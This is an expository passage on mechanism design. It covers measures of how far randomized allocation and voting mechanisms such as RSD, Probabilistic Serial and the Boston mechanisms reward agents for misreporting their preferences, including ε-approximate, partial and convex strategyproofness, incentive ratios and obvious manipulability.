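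Giorgio Martini proved in 2016 that every strategyproof mechanism with equal treatment is sometimes wasteful, if waste includes giving an agent some chance of an object it likes less than one that may go unused. Basteck and Ehlers use the narrower sense of the example, where the agent and the object may both be left over. They show that any strategyproof, ex-post efficient mechanism with equal treatment wastes at least 1/6 at some profile. RSD never wastes more than this with four agents or three objects, so no such mechanism does better in the worst case there. If one instead adds up the probability of waste over all the agents who could use the spare object, the lower bound is 1/4, which RSD attains with three objects.

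It is not known whether RSD is the least wasteful in larger cases. Aytek Erdil showed in 2014 that, when agents can refuse objects, another strategyproof mechanism dominates RSD and wastes less. Random deferred acceptance, which draws priorities for each object and lets agents apply down their lists, can also waste slightly less than 1/6 with four agents and three objects. It does this by giving up ex-post efficiency and treating agents differently when their rankings match but one accepts one more object than the other.

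## Measuring manipulability by the largest possible gain from lying

A strategyproof mechanism cannot be rank efficient, reliably elect Condorcet winners, or be both envy-free and ex-post efficient. A designer may therefore prefer a mechanism that sometimes rewards lying, and will want to know how large the reward can be. One measure is the largest gain in expected utility that any agent could get by misreporting in any situation.

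### The definition of ε

Suppose an agent's true ranking is P, the other agents report R, and the agent considers reporting a false ranking P′. Write φ(j; P, R) for the probability that the mechanism φ gives to alternative j. With utility function u, the lie changes the agent's expected utility by

gain = Σ u(j) × [φ(j; P′, R) − φ(j; P, R)]

where the sum runs over all alternatives, or over all objects in allocation. The mechanism is ε-approximately strategyproof if this gain is never above ε, for any agent, any P, P′ and R, and any u that fits P and takes values between 0 and 1. Its manipulability, ε(φ), is the smallest ε for which this is true. A manipulability of 0 means the mechanism is strategyproof, while a limit of 1 excludes nothing, because no agent can gain more than 1.

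The bound holds for every R, so an agent never gives up more than ε by reporting truthfully, even if everyone else reports strategically. The value of ε depends on the setting as well as the mechanism, and can change with the number of agents or alternatives.

### What a gain of 0.05 means

Utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten leaves its choices unchanged but makes every gain ten times larger. Mennle and Seuken point out that without a limit on utilities, any positive gain could be scaled up past any ε, so only strategyproof mechanisms would meet the bound.

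Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 fixes the scale. A gain of 1 means going from a certain worst outcome to a certain best outcome. For an agent whose utilities fill the whole range, a gain of 0.05 is worth as much as moving five percentage points of probability from the worst outcome to the best.

ε is therefore a share of the gap between an agent's own best and worst outcomes, and these gaps differ between people. Two applicants for subsidised flats may both be able to gain 0.05, although one would barely notice which flat they got and the other urgently needs a ground-floor one. A designer can't add up such gains or convert them into money.

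### Reducing infinitely many utility functions to a finite test

Infinitely many utility functions fit each ranking, so nobody can check the definition directly. Mennle and Seuken prove that checking a few extreme ones is enough.

Suppose an agent ranks a over b over c, with utilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. These are a weighted average of four simple functions, which give 1 to the agent's top few choices and 0 to the rest:

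| Function | a | b | c | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Top choice counts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Top two count | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Everything counts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Any utility function with values between 0 and 1 can be written as a weighted average in the same way. The weight on the function for the top k choices is the drop in utility from choice k to choice k + 1. The function that gives every choice a value of 1 has a weight equal to the utility of the last choice, and the function that gives every choice 0 has a weight of 1 minus the utility of the first. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1.

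The gain formula is linear in u, so an agent's gain from a lie is the weighted average of the gains under the simple functions, with the same weights as for u. Under the function for the top k choices, the gain is the increase in the probability of getting one of those choices. The functions that equal 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere contribute no gain, because a lottery's probabilities add up to 1. So if no lie raises any top-k probability by more than ε, no agent can gain more than ε.

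For the converse, suppose some lie raises a top-k probability by ε + δ, with δ above 0. The simple function for the top k has ties, so it doesn't fit a strict ranking. But we can mix it with any function that does, giving the second one a small weight β. No lie can cost an agent more than 1, so the gain under the mixture is at least (1 − β)(ε + δ) − β. Choosing β = (δ/2)/(ε + δ + 1) makes this ε + δ/2, which is above ε, so the mechanism fails the definition. Hence

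ε(φ) = the largest rise in any top-k probability, over all agents, profiles, lies and k

When ε = 0, this is the stochastic dominance test for exact strategyproofness. Liu and Pycia (2016) use the top-k condition itself as their definition.

The equivalence depends on allowing every utility function between 0 and 1. If the squares of an agent's utilities had to add up to 1, for example, an agent who liked a and b equally and c not at all could value a and b at only 0.71 each. A lie that raised the probability of a or b by 1/3 would gain the agent at most 0.24. The test would still give an upper limit on the gain from lying, but no longer the exact number.

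### Two calculations

In the earlier Uniform Plurality example, the three voters have different first choices. Voter 1, who ranks a over b over c, can make b win for certain by ranking b first. This raises the probability that one of voter 1's true top two choices wins from 2/3 to 1, so voter 1 can gain up to 1/3 by lying.

No other situation allows a larger gain. If two voters share a first choice, it wins, so they have nothing to gain and the third voter can't change the result. If all three first choices differ, the only other lie that changes the outcome elects the liar's last choice. Uniform Plurality's manipulability with three voters and three alternatives is therefore exactly 1/3. If a is worth 1 to voter 1, b is worth v and c is worth 0, voter 1's gain is (2v − 1)/3. This is 0.27 at v = 0.9 and gets close to 1/3 only if voter 1 barely cares whether a or b wins.

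Under PS, agent 1's lie in the three-agent profile changes its chances of a, b and c from 3/4, 0 and 1/4 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so its top-two probability rises by 1/12. Under PS, a lie never raises an agent's chance of getting its first choice, so with three objects a lie can help only by lowering the chance of getting the last one. Checking the remaining profiles shows that no lie lowers that chance by more than 1/12, so the manipulability of PS in this setting is 1/12.

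With three agents and three objects, both versions of the Boston mechanism have a manipulability of 1/3, four times that of PS. If all three agents rank the objects a, b, c, each gets each object with probability 1/3. If one of them lists b first instead, it gets b for certain, so its probability of getting one of its top two objects rises from 2/3 to 1.

### Auditing a mechanism

The finite test gives an auditor a procedure:

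1. Fix the number of agents and alternatives, and list all preference profiles.
2. At each profile, compute the lottery that the mechanism produces.
3. For each agent and each false ranking, compute the lottery after the lie.
4. For each k below the number of alternatives, subtract the honest top-k probability from the one after the lie, using the agent's true ranking both times.
5. Record the largest difference, along with the profile and the lie that produced it.

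With n agents and m alternatives there are (m!)^n profiles, and each one requires n × (m! − 1) × (m − 1) subtractions. If the mechanism is anonymous and neutral, the auditor can greatly reduce this work by fixing one agent and its ranking, and counting only how many of the others report each ranking.

| Agents | Alternatives | All profiles | Profiles left after using symmetry | Subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
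| 3 | 3 | 216 | 21 | 210 |
| 18 | 3 | 10^14 | 26,334 | 263,340 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 × 10^13 | 28 million | 1.9 billion |
| 16 | 4 | 10^22 | 15 billion | 10^12 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 × 10^20 | 19 trillion | 9 × 10^15 |

A plain search can handle more agents as long as there are few alternatives, but with five alternatives even ten agents are too many.

Checking only lies that swap two neighbouring alternatives is enough for exact strategyproofness, but not for ε above 0, because small gains can add up over several swaps. For example, a mechanism for one agent might draw a, b and c with equal probability, except that it moves 0.1 of probability from c to b if the agent reports b, a, c, and 0.2 if it reports b, c, a. No single swap raises a top-k probability by more than 0.1, but an agent who truly ranks a, b, c and reports b, c, a raises its top-two probability by 0.2.

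Estimating lotteries by simulation can also make a strategyproof mechanism appear manipulable. With 10,000 draws, an estimated probability is typically off by up to half a percentage point, and the largest of many thousands of estimated gains from lying tends to be one that these errors have inflated.

Checking only some of the profiles gives only a lower limit on manipulability. *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) gets an upper limit from the most that one voter can change the lottery. If no voter can ever move more than ξ of probability from some alternatives to others, the rule is 2ξ-approximately strategyproof. The factor of 2 isn't needed, because a voter can't gain more from a lie than the probability it moves.

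This limit is easy to prove but can be far too high. Under Random Dictatorship with ten voters, each voter can move a tenth of the probability, yet no voter can gain anything by lying. In the Uniform Plurality example, the lie moves 2/3 of the probability but gains the voter at most 1/3.

### Origins in auctions, and why the measure needs lotteries

Economists first studied approximate strategyproofness in markets with money. Lubin and Parkes survey this work in *Approximate Strategyproofness* (2012). They define an agent's ex post regret as the most it could have gained by lying, given what the others reported. In an auction, regret is an amount of money, so a designer can compare it between bidders. In 2001, David Parkes and colleagues proposed payments for exchanges where people trade bundles of goods, designed to minimise the largest regret while balancing the exchange's budget. In 2004,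 James Schummer studied the trade-off between limiting gains from lying and efficiency when two agents trade two goods.

Lubin and Parkes doubted that the worst-case version was useful without money, because the largest regret would be 1 for any mechanism that wasn't strategyproof. This is true of deterministic rules, where a lie that replaces the winner with one the voter prefers raises some top-k probability from 0 to 1. With lotteries, a lie may move only part of the probability, so manipulability can also take values between 0 and 1. Birrell and Pass applied the idea to voting by lottery, and Mennle and Seuken also credit Carroll's *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives* (2013) with using it to measure how manipulable voting rules are.

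Comparing deterministic rules therefore requires another measure. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, propose one that doesn't use utilities. They argue that rankings give too little information about the size of a gain, since moving from a voter's last choice to the one above it may matter enormously or hardly at all. Their measure is the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot needed to guarantee a result at least as good for that voter as the best lie would give.

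Under plurality voting with n voters, a lie can be worth up to (n − 1)/2 honest votes, rounded up. Under the Borda count with m candidates, the maximum is m − 2, however many people vote. With 101 voters and five candidates, the maximum is 50 under plurality and three under Borda. Berker and colleagues prove that for any rule that treats voters equally and lets every candidate win sometimes, the maximum is at least m − 2 for some number of voters.

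### Do people ignore small gains?

A small ε matters to a designer only if it makes people more honest. Birrell and Pass argue that people often don't bother to lie when the gain is very small. Lying may feel wrong, finding a profitable lie takes effort, and risk-averse voters who don't know how others will vote may not pursue a lie with a small expected gain.

The first two reasons compare the gain from lying with its cost, but ε measures the gain as a share of the stakes, while the cost of working out a lie is probably about the same whatever the stakes. Suppose the difference between the best and worst school is worth $20,000 to a family, and finding a good lie costs it $200 in time and trouble. Under a mechanism with a manipulability of 1/12, lying could gain the family up to about $1,670, so it has good reason to try. If the same mechanism assigns dormitory rooms and the difference between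 the best and worst room is worth $1,000, lying gains at most about $83 and isn't worth the trouble. In general, an agent has a reason to be honest if ε is below the cost of lying divided by the stakes, which is 0.01 for the family choosing a school.

The effort of finding a profitable lie also protects a mechanism less if people can share what they find. One parent may need hours to work out which school to list first, but other parents can copy the answer in minutes.

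Turnout in elections gives another reason to doubt that a small ε makes people truthful. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) discuss the paradox of voting, which Anthony Downs described in 1957. If a voter values a change of outcome at $10,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, voting is worth one cent to them, far less than even $10 of time and hassle. Many people vote anyway, so they must have motives other than the expected gain, and such motives could also lead people to vote tactically when it gains them almost nothing. A small ε removes most of the material reason to lie, but it doesn't predict behaviour by itself, which laboratory experiments test more directly.

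### What a worst-case number hides

Mennle and Seuken give an example of a mechanism with a tiny ε and an obvious, profitable lie. With n agents, it gives an agent some fixed object with probability (n − 1)/n and the object it ranked last with probability 1/n. With 100 agents, the mechanism's manipulability is only 0.01, but every agent gains by ranking its favourite object last, whatever the others report and whatever its utilities. The lie takes no effort to find and carries no risk, so two of Birrell and Pass's three reasons for honesty don't apply.

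With three voters, Uniform Plurality's manipulability is 33 times as high, but a voter gains from lying only if all three first choices differ and the voter values its second choice more than half as much as its first. Uniform Plurality is probably the better choice if the concern is widespread lying. Measures based on how strongly agents prefer one object to the next, such as the degree of strategyproofness, do separate these two cases.

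ε also ignores what a lie does to everyone else. In the PS example, agent 1 gains at most 1/12. But its lie lowers agent 3's chance of its favourite, b, from 1/2 to 1/3, and gives agent 3 more of its second choice, c, instead. If agent 3 cares almost only about b, it loses about 1/6, twice as much as agent 1 can gain.

The definition also covers only one liar at a time. RSD has a manipulability of 0, yet a group can still gain by lying together. Consider again the four agents of whom two rank a, b, c, d and two rank b, a, c, d. Suppose the first two move b to the bottom of their reports, and the other two do the same with a. RSD then never gives anyone their second choice, and each agent's chance of its favourite rises from 5/12 to 1/2, so all four gain. Birrell and Pass also define a group version, which limits the total gain of any coalition up to a given size.

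### When agents don't know what others will report

The worst-case definition allows for an agent who knows exactly what everyone else will report. A Bayesian version instead gives the agent beliefs about the other reports, averages the gain from each lie over those beliefs, and takes the largest average. The result can't exceed the worst-case gain, because an average is never larger than the maximum, and it is often much lower.

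Uniform Plurality with three voters shows how much beliefs matter. Voter 1 ranks a over b over c and considers putting b first.

| What voter 1 believes about the others' first choices | Chances of a, b, c if honest | Chances of a, b, c after the lie | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is b and the other is c | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 |
| Each is b or c with equal probability, independently | 1/6, 5/12, 5/12 | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 1/6 |
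| Each is a, b or c with equal probability, independently | 17/27, 5/27, 5/27 | 5/27, 17/27, 5/27 | None |

If voter 1 thinks all three alternatives are equally popular, lying only moves probability from a to b, which lowers the voter's expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking. If the voter thinks a has little support, lying can raise it.

Lubin and Parkes separate the assumption about how much agents know from the choice of whether to measure the worst case or an average. A designer may assume that agents know each other's reports and still average over profiles. Under the equal-popularity assumption, the other two voters split between b and c with probability 2/9, so a voter who knows their reports gains up to 2/9 × 1/3, or about 0.07, on average by lying. A voter who must choose a ballot without knowing the others' reports gains nothing by lying. An ex-ante measure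 also averages over the agent's own possible rankings, so it can be small even if agents with one ranking gain a lot.

Lubin and Parkes are sceptical of mechanisms that resist manipulation only when participants hold particular beliefs. Participants again have to think about what others will do, the designer can no longer predict behaviour without knowing what participants believe, and researchers can't assume that reports are honest. A mechanism built on the wrong beliefs may also fail. As a compromise, Lubin and Parkes describe a measure in which each participant believes that the others' preferences are drawn independently from one distribution, and the designer assumes the distribution that makes lying most profitable.

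Agents are better informed in some applications than in others. Voters in a one-off committee election may know little about each other's rankings, but families applying to schools can often find out which schools filled up in the first round last year. A designer who assumes that families consider all schools equally popular will therefore probably underestimate how much they can gain by lying.

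## Measuring manipulability by who gains, how often and how visibly

A mechanism's ε is the largest gain any agent could make by lying. It doesn't show which agents can gain, in how many situations, or whether they would notice the opportunity. Researchers have developed separate measures for each of these, and which of two mechanisms is better sometimes depends on the measure used.

### Partial strategyproofness

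In the three-agent PS example, with c worth 0, agent 1 gains by falsely listing b ahead of a only if b is worth more than 3/4 as much as a. An agent who clearly prefers a to b should therefore report honestly.

Mennle and Seuken turn this observation into a general measure. With the value of an agent's worst object set to 0, the agent satisfies the bound r if it values each object at no more than r times the next better one. A mechanism is r-partially strategyproof if no agent who satisfies the bound can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The largest such r is the mechanism's degree of strategyproofness, and a degree of 1 means full strategyproofness. PS has a degree of 3/4 with three agents and three objects, and 1/2 with four of each.

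The bound gets tighter further down the ranking. With r = 1/2 and a first choice worth 1, the second choice can be worth at most 1/2 and the third at most 1/4. An agent with utilities of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 violates this bound, and under PS with four agents it can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose it ranks a > b > c > d, and the others rank b > c > d > a, c > a > b > d, and c > b > d > a. If it reports truthfully, it gets a with probability 3/4 and d with probability 1/4, for an expected utility of 0.75. If it swaps a and b, it gets each with probability 1/2, for an expected utility of 0.83.

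Infinitely many utility functions satisfy the bound, but a finite test covers them all. Multiply an agent's chance of its kth choice by r^k. For every K, the sum of these products over the top K choices must be at least as high under the truth as under any lie. In the three-agent example, K = 2 gives

(3/4)r ≥ (1/2)r + (1/3)r²

which holds exactly when r is at most 3/4. With r = 1, this is the stochastic dominance test. An auditor who has already computed the lotteries needed for ε can use them to compute the degree too.

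### The three axioms

Mennle and Seuken split the earlier swap test for strategyproofness into three conditions, which apply when an agent moves y from directly below x to directly above x.

- **Swap monotonicity:** either the agent's lottery doesn't change at all, or its chance of y rises.
- **Upper invariance:** the agent's chances of the objects it ranks above x and y don't change.
- **Lower invariance:** the agent's chances of the objects it ranks below x and y don't change.

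A strategyproof mechanism satisfies all three. A mechanism has a positive degree of strategyproofness exactly when it satisfies swap monotonicity and upper invariance.

PS breaks only lower invariance. When agent 1 swaps a and b, its chance of c falls from 1/4 to 1/6. Rank-value mechanisms break upper invariance. In the earlier example with 10, 6 and 0 points, agent 1 secures its favourite by swapping the other two objects.

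The proof that two axioms are enough starts from a lie that changes an agent's lottery. Together, the axioms imply that x, the best object whose probability changes, must become less likely. Let δ be the smallest change in any probability that a report can cause in this setting. The agent gains most if lying guarantees the next object, y, when telling the truth would have given x with probability δ and the worst object otherwise. The gain is then u(y) − δu(x), which isn't positive if y is worth at most δ times as much as x. The degree is therefore at least δ. This lower bound can be very loose. For PS with three agents, δ is at most 1/12, while the true degree is 3/4.

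There are two reasons to give up lower invariance rather than swap monotonicity or upper invariance. First, upper invariance stops an agent from improving its chance of a good object by rearranging worse ones, and swap monotonicity alone is equivalent to strategyproofness for mechanisms without lotteries. Second, dropping either of them wouldn't help much with efficiency. Mennle and Seuken report that no ordinally efficient mechanism that treats equals equally satisfies both invariance axioms. They also report that an ordinally efficient mechanism can't combine swap monotonicity and lower invariance if it is anonymous, neutral and non-bossy, which means that no agent can change what others get without changing its own lottery. PS has all these properties except lower invariance.

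### How far the guarantee extends

A designer who knows only that a mechanism has a degree of 3/4 can't promise that honesty is best for any agent outside the bound. Suppose an agent values a at 1, b at 0.8 and c at 0. A mechanism could give this agent each object with probability 1/3 if it ranks a above b, but a with probability 1/12, b with 2/3 and c with 1/4 if it reports b, a, c. This lie changes the chances of a and b by the same amounts as the PS lie, so the mechanism can have a degree of 3/4, but the agent gains about 0.017 by lying. Mennle and Seuken show how to build such a mechanism for every utility function that breaks the bound, even if the mechanism must be anonymous.

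A mechanism may leave more agents with nothing to gain by lying than its degree guarantees. With four agents and four objects, the adaptive Boston mechanism has a degree of 1/3. An agent with utilities 6, 2, 1 and 0 exceeds this bound, since its third choice is worth half as much as its second, but it can never gain by lying. For PS with three or four agents and as many objects, the agents who meet the bound are exactly those who can't gain by lying. With five of each, some agents who don't meet it can't gain either.

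Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness*, show that if no agent within the bound r gains by swapping two neighbouring objects in their ranking, the mechanism is r²-partially strategyproof against all lies. With four or more objects, no exponent smaller than 2 works in general. The proof moves in a straight line from the agent's true utilities to utilities that fit the lie, so that the ranking changes by one swap at a time, and then combines the guarantees for the individual swaps. With five objects, an auditor can check 4 swaps per ranking instead of 119 lies, and if no agent gains from a swap at r = 0.9, the mechanism's degree of strategyproofness is at least 0.81.

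It is unclear what degree is high enough, and Mennle and Seuken doubt that there is a universal answer. They suggest using surveys, or data from systems in which people bid points, to estimate how strongly people in a given market prefer one object to the next.

### How the degree relates to ε

A degree close to 1 forces ε to be small. Mennle and Seuken show that a mechanism with degree r and m objects satisfies

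ε ≤ (1 − r) + (1 − r²) + … + (1 − r^m)

This bound is often useless. For PS with three objects and r = 3/4, it equals 0.25 + 0.44 + 0.58, or about 1.27, although no gain can exceed 1. The largest actual gain is 1/12.

The finite test gives a sharper bound. Let X be an agent's chance of getting one of its top K choices when it reports honestly, and Y its chance when it lies. The weights in the test run from r down to r^K, so the test implies r^K × Y ≤ r × X, or X ≥ r^(K−1) × Y. The lie therefore raises the top-K chance by at most 1 − r^(K−1). Only values of K up to m − 1 matter, so ε is at most 1 − r^(m−2). For PS with three objects, this bound is 1/4, which is still three times the true value.

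Together, the two measures imply that an agent facing PS with three objects does best by reporting truthfully if the second choice is worth at most 3/4 as much as the first. Otherwise, the agent can gain by lying at most 1/12 of the difference in value between the best and worst objects.

A mechanism with a small ε can still have a low degree. The earlier mechanism that gives agents their reported last choice with probability 1/n has an ε of 1/n but a degree of 0. Uniform Plurality with three voters has an ε of 1/3 and a degree of 1/2.

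### Weak and convex strategyproofness

Balbuzanov's *Convex Strategyproofness with an Application to the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism* gives an example of how little weak strategyproofness can guarantee. In the example, an agent prefers a to b and b to c, and can misreport this ranking in two ways.

| Report | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
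| Lie 1 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Lie 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 |

Neither lie dominates the truth, which is consistent with weak strategyproofness. But if a is worth 1 and c is worth 0, an agent gains from lie 1 when b is worth more than 0.025, and from lie 2 when b is worth less than about 0.37. Every agent with this ranking therefore gains from at least one lie.

Convex strategyproofness rules this out by requiring at least one utility function under which the truth beats all lies. Balbuzanov proves that this is equivalent to requiring that no random mixture of lies dominates the truth. In the example, tossing a coin between the two lies gives chances of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, which dominate the chances from telling the truth. PS is convex strategyproof.

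Any positive degree of strategyproofness implies convex strategyproofness, which in turn implies weak strategyproofness. The reverse doesn't hold. Mennle and Seuken describe a mechanism for one agent that is convex strategyproof but has a degree of 0. It gives chances of 0, 1/2 and 1/2 for a, b and c if the agent ranks b over c, and 1/4, 0 and 3/4 if the agent ranks c over b. If c is worth 0, an agent who ranks a, b, c gains by lying when a is worth more than twice b, and is honest when a is worth less than that. Convex and weak strategyproofness are pass-or-fail tests, and a mechanism can pass them even if honesty is best for very few agents.

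### Strategyproofness for a chosen set of utilities

Lederer's U-strategyproofness lets the designer pick a set U of utility functions and requires only that voters whose utilities are in U can't gain by misreporting. Partial strategyproofness is the case in which U contains the utilities that satisfy the bound r. Choosing another set makes sense if the designer knows something about the voters, for example that nobody is nearly indifferent between two very different candidates.

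This allows more decisive voting rules than Random Dictatorship. One of Lederer's rules elects an alternative for certain if all but at most k voters rank it first, and otherwise runs Random Dictatorship. The incentive to lie is strongest for a voter whose second choice is one vote short of winning for certain, while k other voters support their least favourite alternative. By voting for the second choice, this voter gives up a 1/n chance of their favourite and removes a k/n chance of the worst alternative. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, honesty is best if the second choice is worth at most 1/(k + 1). This threshold is 1/2 for k = 1, but only 1/11 for k = 10.

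Another rule, OMNI*, elects any alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. If there is none, it draws uniformly from the alternatives that at least one voter ranks first. Here the condition doesn't depend on the number of voters. The gap between a voter's first and second choices must be at least the sum of the gaps between the second choice and each worse alternative. For example, if a voter values the lower four of five alternatives at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the favourite must be worth at least 9. Lederer shows that rules that depend only on how many voters place each alternative at each rank can't do much better than these two.

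No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists is strategyproof, even if every voter assigns the same utility to each rank, such as 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for their first to fourth choices. This holds for at least four alternatives and at least five voters, though the proof doesn't cover six or eight voters.

The argument uses two cycles. In the first, three voters rank x, y, …, z; y, z, …, x; and z, x, …, y. Each voter can make their second choice the Condorcet winner by moving it to the top, so voting honestly must already give each of them at least u, the value of a second choice. Each of x, y and z is the best alternative for one voter, second for another and last for the third, so electing any of them gives the voters an average of (1 + u)/3. Electing anything else gives them less than u. Honesty can therefore be best only if u is at most 1/2. The second cycle involves five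 voters who could create it by lying when their second-to-last choice is the Condorcet winner. A similar calculation shows that this choice must be worth at least 1/2. With four or more alternatives, both bounds can't hold, because a second choice is worth more than a second-to-last one.

With three alternatives, the second choice is also the second-to-last, so it must be worth exactly 1/2. For voters with these utilities, the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise picks one of the three alternatives uniformly at random, is strategyproof. With an odd number of voters, it is the only strategyproof rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

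Near-indifference between voters' top two choices also limits what ex-post efficient rules can achieve. Suppose the utility gap between each voter's first and second choices is 1% of the gap between the second and third. If 60% of these voters rank an alternative first, no ex-post efficient rule that is strategyproof for them can guarantee it a 62% chance of winning. Random Dictatorship guarantees it 60%.

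U-strategyproofness depends on the designer's knowledge of the voters. If some voters' utilities lie outside U, it doesn't limit how much they can gain.

### Counting and comparing situations

An older approach, described in *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021), measures the share of preference profiles at which someone can gain by lying, but not how much they gain. With three agents and three objects, someone can gain at 54 of the 216 profiles under PS and at only 24 under Boston, yet the largest gain is 1/12 under PS and 1/3 under Boston. In *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule*, Wang, Wei and Zhang (2020) report a similar problem with a 2018 experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, which found PS manipulable at almost every profile for many combinations of agents and objects but didn't show how large the gains were.

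The share also usually treats all profiles as equally likely, although in real school choice many families want the same few schools. This matters for the Boston mechanism, which with three agents is manipulable exactly at the profiles where all three have the same first choice.

In 2013, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez proposed comparing two mechanisms situation by situation, and used this to study school admissions reforms in Chicago and England. In the version that Mennle and Seuken use for lotteries, mechanism g is at least as manipulable as mechanism f if any agent who can gain by lying under f can also gain by lying under g, with the same utilities and the same reports from others. This needs no assumption about which profiles are common. It also never contradicts the degree of strategyproofness, because if g is at least as manipulable as f, its degree can't be higher. But often two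 mechanisms can't be ranked, because each lets agents gain by lying in some situations where the other doesn't. Even when they can be ranked, the comparison doesn't show how much agents gain.

### Incentive ratios

The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a lie can multiply an agent's expected utility. Wang and colleagues prove that it is at most 3/2 for PS when there are at least as many agents as objects. As with ε, the worst case depends only on utilities close to 0 or 1, so the ratio is the largest factor by which a lie can raise any top-k chance. In the three-agent PS example, the top-two chance rises from 3/4 to 5/6, a ratio of 10/9. The highest ratio for PS with three agents and three objects is 9/8, compared with 3/2 for Boston.

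A ratio can be large even when the gain is tiny. If a lie raises an agent's chance of an acceptable object from 1% to 3%, it triples the agent's expected utility but adds only 0.02 to it. The ratio may be the better measure for agents who would otherwise get almost nothing, and ε for agents who lie only if the gain exceeds a fixed threshold. Multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't change the ratio, but adding a constant to them does, so the ratio depends on which outcome is given zero utility.

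Wang and colleagues point out that their bound does not account for how likely the worst case is, and that the example that reaches the bound is artificial. The bound also assumes that the agent knows all other reports and finds the best lie. Finding that lie is NP-hard under PS, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. In the paper's experiments, the average gain was small even with few agents and objects.

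### Obvious manipulations

In 2020, Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed asking whether people would notice a profitable lie. They assume that people can recognise the best and worst outcomes of each report, even if they cannot work out what happens in every situation. As *A Note on Obvious Manipulations of Quantile Stable Mechanisms* (2025) explains, a profitable lie is obvious if its worst possible outcome is better than the truth's worst, or if its best possible outcome is better than the truth's best.

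Both the naive and adaptive versions of the Boston mechanism are obviously manipulable when priorities are fixed. Suppose a family prefers school a but has top priority at b. If it lists a first, both schools may fill up in round one, leaving it with a school it likes less than b. If it lists b first, it is certain to get b. By contrast, *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) proves that the mechanism minimising the average rank of the assigned objects is manipulable but not obviously so. The rank-minimizing mechanism is a rank-value mechanism with evenly spaced points, so it fails even weak strategyproofness.

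This approach needs no assumptions about what agents believe, but it can miss lies that are easy to find in practice. Under Uniform Plurality with at least three voters, the other voters can elect any alternative, however one voter votes. Every ballot therefore has the same best and worst outcomes, so no lie is obvious. But supporters of a candidate who is far behind in the polls can easily see that they might do better by voting for someone else.

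*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) instead counts how many other participants' reports an agent must know to find a lie that sometimes helps and never hurts. In the adaptive Boston mechanism, an agent needs to know at most two when schools also report rankings of students. A student who knows that a rival will apply first to the student's favourite school, and that the school prefers the rival, can safely list another school first.

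### Where the measures disagree: two Boston mechanisms

The naive and adaptive Boston mechanisms, which differ in whether rejected students skip full schools, always produce the same lotteries with three students and three schools. *Trade-offs in School Choice* (Mennle and Seuken, 2014) gives an example with four students and four single-seat schools, in which a single lottery sets the priorities.

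| Student | Ranking | Naive: chances of a, b, c, d | Adaptive: chances of a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 1/3, 0, 0, 2/3 | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | a, c, b, d | 1/3, 0, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 4 | b, a, c, d | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

In the earlier comparison, student 1 gains under the naive version by listing c second instead of b, which is already full. Under the adaptive version, the student gets the same improvement without lying. So the naive version isn't even weakly strategyproof. It also breaks swap monotonicity, because moving b back above c changes the student's lottery without raising their chance of b. Its degree of strategyproofness is therefore 0.

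Other students may have more reason to lie under the adaptive version. Suppose student 2 values a at 1, c at 0.6, b at 0.1 and d at 0. Listing c first guarantees c, worth 0.6. Honesty is worth 0.63 under the naive version but only 0.53 under the adaptive one, because student 1 now also competes for c. Student 2 therefore gains by lying only under the adaptive version, while student 1, with utilities of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, gains only under the naive one. Pathak and Sönmez's comparison therefore can't rank the two when a lottery sets priorities. Mennle and Seuken report that it ranks them as equally manipulable when priorities are fixed and strict.

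The largest possible gain from misreporting is smaller under the adaptive version. Under the naive version, student 1 has a 1/3 chance of getting one of their top three schools if honest, but can get c for certain by listing it first. This gain of 2/3 is the largest possible with four students and four schools. Under the adaptive version, the largest gain is 1/2, which occurs when all four students prefer the schools in the order a, b, c, d and one of them lists b first.

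However, the naive version does better for honest students as a group. In the example, an average of three students get one of their top two schools under the naive version, compared with 2⅔ under the adaptive version. Mennle and Seuken find the same ranking using preference data from Mexico City's high school admissions. If a designer is confident that families will be honest anyway, the naive version may be the better choice.

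The table below lists the question each measure is used to answer. Except where noted, the results are for four students and four schools with one seat each, and a lottery sets priority.

| Question | Measure | Naive Boston | Adaptive Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can anyone gain? | Manipulability, ε | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| By what factor can a lie raise someone's utility? | Incentive ratio | 3 | 2 |
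| Who can safely be advised to be honest? | Degree of strategyproofness | 0 | 1/3 |
| Is honesty best for people with known utilities, such as 6, 2, 1 and 0? | U-strategyproofness | No | Yes |
| Does every possible lie have a downside for someone with that ranking? | Weak strategyproofness | No | Yes |
| Is there any utility function for which honesty beats all lies? | Convex strategyproofness | Not always | Yes |
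| At how many profiles can someone gain? | Share of manipulable profiles | 24 of 216, with three students and schools | The same |
| Does one mechanism allow every profitable lie that the other does? | Pathak and Sönmez's comparison | No | No |
| Can people spot a good lie from the best and worst cases alone? | Obvious manipulability | Yes, if they have a guaranteed seat | Yes, if they have a guaranteed seat |

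## How manipulability changes with the number of participants

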